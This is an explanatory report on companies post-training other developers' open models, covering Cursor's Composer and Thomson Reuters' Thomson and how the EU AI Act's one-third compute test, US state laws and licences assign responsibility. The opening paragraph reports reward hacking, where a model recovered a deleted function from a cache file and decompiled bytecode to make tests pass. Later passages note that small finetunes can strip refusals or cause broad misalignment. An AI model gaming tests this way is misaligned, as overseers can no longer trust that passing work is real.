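Training also produced new kinds of reward hacking. In one type of practice task, the model had to rebuild a missing feature so that the project's tests passed. Cursor found that the model once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Microsoft dealt with similar tricks while training its own coding model, so a downstream company that trains on this scale also faces a developer's problems.

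### Disclosure and the share of compute

Outside reports identified Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2 before Cursor's technical report did. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's response of 20 March, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's later technical report, which cites a web page accessed on 24 March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor named the base model in the launch post.

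Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85 percent of the model's compute goes into "additional training and RL". A figure of about three quarters has circulated for Composer 2. If Moonshot's training makes up the rest in both cases, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot on Composer 2 and about 5.7 times as much on Composer 2.5.

If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for that run. The token count is an assumption, chosen only because it lies between Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion and Inkling's 45 trillion. If Cursor's share of the total compute was 85 percent, Cursor would have added about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than all of Inkling's pretraining.

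Cursor may well have used that much compute, but its announcement doesn't explain what it counted. The total could include or leave out Moonshot's post-training, Cursor's failed experiments and the practice answers the model generated during reinforcement learning. It also matters whether Cursor counted FLOP or chip time, because reinforcement learning usually takes up a much larger share of chip time than of FLOP. The main text of the Composer 2 report doesn't settle the question for that earlier model, because it gives no totals by stage.

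Even an exact figure would be a better measure of effort than of where the model's abilities came from, because Composer 2.5 still depends on what Kimi K2.5 learned before Cursor began training it.

### How Thomson Reuters trained Thomson

Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, the tax service Checkpoint and the Reuters news agency. It also sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. According to Lorica, the company first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA finetuning. The finetuned models improved on the tasks they were trained for and got worse at others.

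The company then built a much larger training process. In *Thomson*, the technical report on the resulting model, Chen, Parker and colleagues say they started from the post-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The GPU-hours below are calculated from the chip counts and running times they report.

| Stage | Purpose | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
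| Value realignment | Change the answers to politically contested questions | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | Add knowledge of law, tax and news | 36,337 |
| Preference training, two rounds | Recover general skills and prepare for work with tools | 1,002 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | Identity, safety, citations and general questions | 15,360 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | Carry out long research tasks from start to finish | 35,144 |

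The realignment was a joint project with Imperial College London. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that drew slanted answers with its activity on neutral prompts. They used the average difference as a direction and edited the weights to remove it, making the edit where it should disturb other outputs least. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers in which the better one reflected the Public AI Constitution, a public document of principles. Deciding a model's values is about as general as post-training goals get, and here a downstream company did it. The work used 0.2 percent of the company's chip time.

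For continued pretraining, the data company DatologyAI helped select 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion, twice as many as Olmo 3's main mid-training run used. The mixture had three roughly equal parts: the company's own documents and other selected domain text, rewritten versions of such documents, and general data for replay. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion about prison transfers into a lesson with headings, questions and answers. Chen and colleagues say this stage is closer to mid-training, because so much of the data resembles the material a model sees in post-training.

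### Training hard and then merging back

Continued pretraining damaged the assistant behaviour that Alibaba had trained into Qwen, as it did in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with company documents. Chen and colleagues tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs, which all reduced the damage but also reduced what the model learned about law by about as much. After post-training, none of these versions was better in assistant behaviour or legal knowledge than a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

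This is compatible with Lorica's account of the early LoRA trials. LoRA can cause less forgetting than full finetuning and still cause too much for a product that has to follow a lawyer's instructions.

What worked was to train all the weights hard and then move them part of the way back:

W_merged = (1 − α) W_before + α W_after

W_before is the weights just before continued pretraining, W_after is the weights just after it, and α is the share of the change to keep. If a weight went from 1 to 3 and α is 0.25, the merged weight is 1.5. In the single-weight model of forgetting used earlier, merging would give the same result as a penalty for drift, so that model can't explain why merging did better. The team tried four learning rates, four amounts of data and a range of values for α, and found that aggressive training followed by a merge that kept a smaller part of the change beat gentler training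 on both legal and general tests.

The team left out a separate SFT stage and took Thomson straight from merging to DPO, and then to reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate citation. It had found that SFT tends to change a model's behaviour aggressively and cause rapid forgetting, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. In the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims that their cited sources fully supported rose from about 47 to 65 percent during the first reinforcement learning stage, while uncited claims fell from 13 percent to about 1 percent.

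Chen and colleagues estimate that training the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, including 2.5 × 10^23 for continued pretraining. These figures are probably too high. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass of 200 billion tokens through a 17-billion-parameter model takes 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twelfth of the reported figure for continued pretraining. Two passes would still take only about a sixth of it. The team multiplied chip time by an assumed 85 percent of the chips' peak speed, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining reached about 41 percent.

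### Turning lawyers' judgement into training data

Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 attorney-editors, who write and check its legal material. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains why the company didn't simply train on their published work. A finished article leaves out the authorities an editor rejected and the reasons for narrowing a claim, and much of the expertise lies in those decisions.

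So the company had experienced lawyers spend months writing rubrics for difficult research questions. A good answer might need fifteen components, and one with only nine might seem plausible but be inadequate. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers with a particular client, jurisdiction and stage of a case in mind. Lawyers who had recently practised added commercial judgement. For example, an indemnity clause is important in most commercial contracts but seldom in a confidentiality agreement, and a model that flags it with equal urgency in both wastes a lawyer's time.

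Good lawyers also disagree about how good an answer is. In one published test that Kardos-Nyheim cites, three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten, and their scores varied by almost two points on average. A model trained on such scores without further work might learn a blend of incompatible standards. Thomson Reuters therefore trained its annotators on worked examples and treated a drop in agreement as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

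The law firm will have the same problem when two partners mark its 200 test letters. It can resolve the problem in a meeting, whereas Thomson Reuters needed an ongoing process.

### What the extra training achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the original Qwen model, the realigned version (Snowdon), and the finished Thomson under the same conditions. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
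|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average of ten tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Long legal tasks with tools (Harvey benchmark) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

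Thomson's overall average was 78.5, against 73.0 for Qwen and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. About half of the gain over Qwen comes from two of the 24 tests in that average, political neutrality and long documents. Oddly, Snowdon already showed almost all of the long-document improvement after a short stage that dealt with values, so the original model's score of 53.0 on long documents may reflect a quirk in how it handled the test.

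The improvement in law is more convincing, particularly the 15-point gain on a benchmark created by Harvey, an outside legal AI company. Legal research reports improved by only 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding, but their figures also show small losses in factual accuracy and resistance to adversarial prompts.

Snowdon's results suggest that changing a model's values cheaply can make it more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. In a separate test, realignment lowered its refusal of unsafe requests by only 0.8 points, but its score on adversarial prompts fell by 17. Later training recovered most of the loss.

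Thomson Reuters also ran more than 3,000 blind comparisons of complete systems. Experts preferred Thomson 54 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 33 percent, and the rest were ties. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and a Reuters news feed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the open web. Thomson Reuters argues that training produces gains that access to content alone does not. These comparisons can't establish that, because Thomson had both the training and the content. SiliconANGLE reports that in internal tests Thomson was broadly competitive when every model had only the web, and equal or slightly better once it had the company's content.

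Independent evidence is still limited. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* quotes Jonathan Choi, a law professor who gave Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from his corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, and he preferred Thomson's answers overall, partly because they linked to treatises.

### The cost, and Thomson's share of the work

The final training run cost under $450,000, at about $5 per GPU-hour. That is about 1 percent of the cost of the whole effort, which Chen and colleagues estimate at about $40 million, including staff, experiments, outside vendors and experts' pay. Much of the rest went into tools and data that the company can reuse when it moves to a newer open model, which Kardos-Nyheim says it has already done many times.

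The technical team had at most three dozen people and never used more than 368 chips at once. That is small for a large developer, but few law firms could consider a project of this size, and fewer still have decades of annotated case law to train on.

Thomson handles about 5 to 10 percent of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's own product, Lorica reports from an interview with the chief technology officer, Joel Hron. It mainly reads large collections of documents, such as the contracts a buyer has to check before taking over a company. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. Thomson may justify its $40 million cost if it is cheaper and better at reading contracts in bulk, but that is a lot to recover from such a small share of one product's use.

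### Developers that train for professions

Developers have specialised most visibly in programming. When Cursor launched the first Composer in 2025, Willison compared it to GPT-5-Codex and Qwen3-Coder, coding models from OpenAI and Alibaba. These two are post-trained models if classified by who trained them, though like Composer they serve a single occupation.

A developer can also put specialist training into its general model, as Microsoft did with its coding specialist. In Cursor's tests, OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 beat the earlier specialist GPT-5.3 Codex on all three benchmarks. This shows that a newer general model can quickly overtake a specialist one, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI reused the specialist's training.

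LegalTech Talk's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Tests Custom LLM from OpenAI*, a press release, describes how the OpenAI and CoCounsel teams built a custom version of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, for legal work. Thomson Reuters supplied the data and domain knowledge, and OpenAI helped train its own model. Sharon Zhou recommends a similar arrangement to most enterprises.

Developers also build tests from professional work. OpenAI made GDPval, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used for Thomson, from tasks in a range of occupations. Such tests give developers a target well outside mathematics and code.

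General models are already strong in law. On Stanford's LegalBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3 and Thomson scored 82.3. Gemini also beat Thomson on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, by 95.9 to 90.8, and Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on a set of law-school exam questions, by 93.9 to 82.9. Thomson did better on queries written by practising lawyers, scoring 89.2 against 86.4 for Gemini and 85.4 for Opus.

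Kardos-Nyheim recalls that in 2022 and 2023 most people in the field expected general models to take on professional work simply by getting smarter. The exam results suggest they were partly right. Thomson's remaining lead is in messier tasks, where it helps to know what a lawyer would do with the answer.

### A broken division or a few new developers

These cases could suggest that the division of labour has broken down. Cursor trained a model's manners and Thomson Reuters trained a model's values, which people associate with developers, while OpenAI and Alibaba specialised models for programmers, as finetuners are expected to do. Other companies also train models that someone else developed. Harvey, which makes legal software, launched Tenet, a model it made by post-training Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, the launch came the day before Thomson Reuters' announcement. Lorica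 reports that Cisco continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text.

The other reading is that a few companies now do the work of a developer at every stage except the first, while everyone else carries on as before. Thomson Reuters is publishing the smaller Thomson model's weights for academic and non-commercial use, which gives it downstream users of its own. Cursor says it is going further by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

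Surveys by Pan and colleagues and by DataTalks.Club suggest that most organisations don't post-train models. Some in the legal industry also doubt the value of doing so. In Artificial Lawyer's *Law Punx* (2025), Scott Stevenson of the contract software company Spellbook calls fine-tuning "a fairly useless technique a lot of the time" and highly overrated compared with other ways of making models work for lawyers. He sells a competing approach and was speaking before Thomson and Tenet appeared, but most of the surveyed teams also do without fine-tuning.

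The second reading fits the evidence better, though money isn't the only difference between the two groups. C3 AI trained its own model with what Lorica describes as a small data-science group. Like Cursor and Thomson Reuters, it has a reliable way to test the results, enough repeated work to make a specialised model worthwhile, and material that outside developers lack. A company with all three can do much of a developer's work without a frontier laboratory's budget.

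Calling such companies developers is still a loose use of the word, because all of these models depend on somebody else's pretraining. It is more accurate to choose the label for each model than to give a company one label. Cursor was a downstream user of Kimi K2.5 when it trained Composer 2.5, and it will be a developer of the model it is now training from scratch.

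## How laws and licences decide who answers for a modified model

How much of Composer 2.5 is Cursor's work also matters legally. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (roughly the Act's term for a foundation model). The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act states that others may modify a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider.

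The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines don't cover liability, so a tenant seeking compensation for the law firm's bad advice would have to rely on other laws.

### Later training by the original provider

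Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. A provider's own post-training therefore doesn't create a new model, however much compute it uses. On this reading, Olmo 3.1 counts as the same model as Olmo 3.

In return, the provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

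Under the Commission's draft, the original provider's own changes could have created a new model, but the final text applies the compute threshold only to downstream actors, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The guidelines therefore classify training by who does it. The Commission treats finetuning as one way of modifying a model. If Meta and a bank ran the same script on the same Llama checkpoint, only the bank would have to check whether it had become the provider of a new model.

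It is harder to say who modified a model when the finetuning is done through a hosted service. The Commission would decide case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the law firm uploaded its letters to a service that never released the weights, the service might count as the modifier. The firm could hardly argue this if it had downloaded the model and trained it on its own machines.

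### The one-third test

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Finetuning all its weights on 10 million tokens, or four passes through the law firm's 2,500 letters, would take about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute. To reach a third of the original compute, the firm would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, or two million passes through the letters. With LoRA, which takes about a third less compute per token, it would need about 7.5 trillion tokens.

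Developers often don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

The table shows how many tokens full finetuning of the 70-billion-parameter model would need to reach each threshold. The last row shows the threshold in the April 2025 draft, which was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

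| Case | Threshold in FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| Draft of April 2025 | 3 × 10^21 | 7 billion |

For this model, the final test sets a threshold about 700 times higher than the draft did, if the modifier knows the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know it and the model has no systemic risk, the threshold is 63 times lower than if the modifier knew. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers for the same modifications.

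### Which compute counts

For a model without systemic risk, compute counts only if it directly contributes to updating the weights. That probably excludes the compute used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning, though the guidelines don't mention those answers by name.

The count is broader for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and training separate reward models doesn't count. Companies may estimate compute from either chip time or the model's architecture, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent.

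### What a new provider has to do

A company that passes the test has to document only its own changes, apply a copyright policy only to the data it added, and publish a summary of those data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

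A company can also become responsible for a model without training it. If the original developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there should count as the model's provider.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products built on models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes result in a high-risk system may become its provider. These rules depend on the system's purpose, not the amount of training. A company that finetuned a model on a few thousand CVs to rank job applicants would use far less than a third of the original compute, but its system would probably be high-risk. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027.

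### Cursor's figures

If Moonshot did the rest of the training, Cursor's 85 percent share of the compute for Composer 2.5 is about 17 times the threshold, and its unconfirmed three-quarters share for Composer 2 is 9 times the threshold. Any share above 25 percent would exceed the threshold.

The guidelines count Moonshot's post-training as part of the original model and exclude Cursor's failed experiments. The shares are still uncertain because Cursor may have measured chip time, which exaggerates reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP. If Cursor's chips did a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as Moonshot's, Cursor's compute would be 0.57 times Moonshot's for Composer 2.5, which would still pass the test, and 0.30 times for Composer 2, which would narrowly fail it.

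Composer 2.5 may have systemic risk even if Kimi K2.5 doesn't, because a company that starts from existing weights has to include the compute that went into them in its total. If Moonshot trained Kimi on 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, and the 85 percent refers to FLOP, the two companies used about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP between them. On the same reading of the 85 percent, the total would be below 10^25 only if Moonshot had used fewer than about 8 trillion tokens. Cursor could still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so shouldn't have the extra duties.

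All this assumes that a coding model is general-purpose. The Commission counts code as text, so a model that writes code and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train meets the basic criterion. The Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. Its examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and sharpening images, all trained with 10^24 FLOP.

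Composer doesn't look much like any of these. It reads requests in ordinary language, plans long jobs, explains its work and uses a terminal, and it inherited broad knowledge from Kimi. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission said that a model finetuned to excel in one domain may still be general enough to meet the definition. The Commission would probably have the better argument even if Cursor replied that its training and product serve one profession, because the definition depends on what a model can do, whatever product it comes in.

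### Thomson Reuters' figures

Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters estimated that training Thomson took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its starting model, Qwen3.5, uses 17 billion parameters on each token, so Thomson's training would be less than a third of the original compute if Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. This report has no figure for the number of tokens, but the estimate for Thomson is probably several times too high. If the real figure is a sixth of the estimate, Thomson would stay below a third even if Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on only 5.5 trillion tokens, the number used for Olmo 3.

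The fixed thresholds could reverse this result. If Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate Alibaba's compute, and Qwen3.5 had no systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The company's own estimate is 14 times that. By the rule of thumb, one pass of its continued pretraining took 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit, but a second pass would exceed it, and reinforcement learning would add more.

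Thomson Reuters could reasonably say it can estimate Alibaba's compute from the model's size and a rough idea of how many tokens developers use. But it would then be relying on a guess about another company's training to show that it isn't a provider.

### Small runs that change a model greatly

Compute is a poor measure of how much finetuning changes a model's behaviour. Finetuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Thomson Reuters' brief edit to Qwen's political answers left the model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

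*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes two ways a modification can raise risk, by making the model more capable or by damaging the original developer's safeguards. Either can happen by accident. For example, a company that trains a model to find faults in its own software may also make it better at attacking other people's software.

The one-third test might identify some large gains in capability, but it is almost useless for identifying damage to safeguards, which can take very little compute. If someone downloads a model with systemic risk and trains it for an afternoon to comply with every request, they probably won't become its provider under the test, even though the modified model could be much more dangerous than the original.

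The guidelines could still cover a modification that uses little compute, because compute is only an indicative criterion. The underlying standard is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing its refusals could well do so. But the European Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company reading the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it has no duties as a model provider.

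### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The Commission chose compute as the criterion because it wanted something that many small organisations could check easily. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but companies can usually estimate how much they used, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities takes expertise that a law firm, for example, doesn't have. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

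It chose a relative threshold so that the test would be equally strict for large and small models. Training on the same data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed limit would be stricter for users of large models.

This argument justifies adjusting the threshold for parameters but not for training tokens. Suppose developers train two 8-billion-parameter models, one on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A company that trains each on another trillion tokens adds 50 percent to the first model's compute but only 7 percent to the second's. The company becomes the provider of the first but not the second, although it ran the same training on models of the same size. The Commission could reasonably answer that the additional tokens account for a smaller share of what the second model has learned, but that share has little to do with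 how dangerous the model is.

The case for a high threshold is stronger if most finetuning resembles the law firm's. Under a low threshold, thousands of such firms would have to produce documents that few people would read, while anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards could ignore the rules. The original provider also keeps its own duties. The Commission says that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications. Thinking Machines anticipated such a modification when it finetuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested the result before release.

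The division of responsibility is still unclear in places. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises providers and their customers to deal with it in their contracts. That can work for a company negotiating with a supplier, but someone who downloads a free model usually gets only a standard licence.

### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compared three approaches before the Commission published its guidelines.

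Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. These rules would apply to the developer who made the change, but that developer may know too little about the original model to test it properly. Downstream developers are also numerous and varied, so the law would need criteria to identify the few who could raise risk to an unacceptable level.

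Another approach is to make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. This works best for hosted finetuning, because the developer loses control once people download the weights. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might become too restrictive, and that the regulator might be unable to act if the developers' safeguards failed.

Instead of adding new regulation, governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, the law on compensation for harm, applies to downstream developers. This would cost a downstream developer such as a law firm very little, but it would probably do even less than new regulation to stop someone who removes safeguards deliberately and anonymously.

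Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including downstream risks in any rules for original developers. They would place direct duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems more sensible than lowering the compute threshold for everyone, since even a threshold a thousand times lower would miss most finetuning that removes refusals. A narrower rule could require anyone who releases a modified version of a model with systemic risk to repeat a set of safety tests, however little compute the modification used. The results would be rough, but they would reflect how the modification changed the model.

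### Revision and enforcement in 2026

The one-third test doesn't appear to have changed since 2025. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the amendments Mayer Brown describes concerns people who modify models. The Commission planned to review its compute thresholds that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account of an internal note. If the review raised the 10^23 or 10^25 threshold, the corresponding fixed limit for modifiers would also rise, because it is a third of that threshold.

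The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned safety and security. More than 30 went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over the one-third test, though the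 Commission hasn't named most of the companies it contacted.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A company like Cursor might therefore settle its status privately, and others would learn little from the outcome.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims, such as those about compute. The uncertainty over Cursor's 85 percent figure illustrates why that would help.

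### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a much higher threshold. It applies to "frontier models", foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

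This wording clearly includes a developer's own post-training. It is less clear whether it covers a company that finetunes another company's frontier model. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train it. The law firm would have used only a tiny part of that total, so the most natural reading excludes it. Composer 2.5 would fall below the threshold on either reading, because the two companies' combined work used an estimated 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of 10^26.

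New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition of a frontier model, which had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. The definition had no separate clause on later finetuning, but it included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The EU guidelines are more lenient on distillation because a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model.

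Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The June definition is therefore a poor guide to New York's current rules, but it shows another way to decide which later training matters. Under California's wording, a company adds up the operations from each stage of training. The June definition also took into account where a model's abilities came from.

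Neither SB 53 nor the June version of the RAISE Act has an equivalent of the one-third test. A downstream company could use more compute than the original developer and still have no duties under either, as long as the total stayed below 10^26 operations.

### Licence terms for derivatives

A licence can bind a downstream user who is far below every legal threshold. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 applies to derivatives no matter how little training went into them. Anyone who distributes one, or offers a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". If they used Llama or its output to train or improve another model that they distribute, that model's name must begin with "Llama". The Allen Institute for AI therefore named its Tülu 3 model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B.

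If the law firm finetuned Llama 3.1, it would need to rename the model if it sold access to other firms, but not if it used the model only internally. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 need a separate licence from Meta.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which also covers derivatives. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. A small company can finetune Kimi and sell the result under any name, provided it keeps the copyright notice.

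Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, well above the revenue limit. It launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi, but this may not have broken the licence, because the commercial partnership that Moonshot described could have had its own terms.

The licence also affects the original developer's legal duties. Under the AI Act, providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Commission doesn't consider a licence open-source if it restricts commercial use or requires an additional licence above a certain number of users.

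Llama's 700-million-user clause would therefore disqualify it from the exemption. The non-commercial terms for the smaller Thomson model would also disqualify that model, if Thomson Reuters counts as its provider. Kimi's licence is harder to judge, because the Commission allows licences to require attribution but not to restrict use based on a product's size. Inkling has a permissive licence, but its estimated pretraining compute is just above the systemic-risk threshold, so Thinking Machines probably couldn't use the exemption either.
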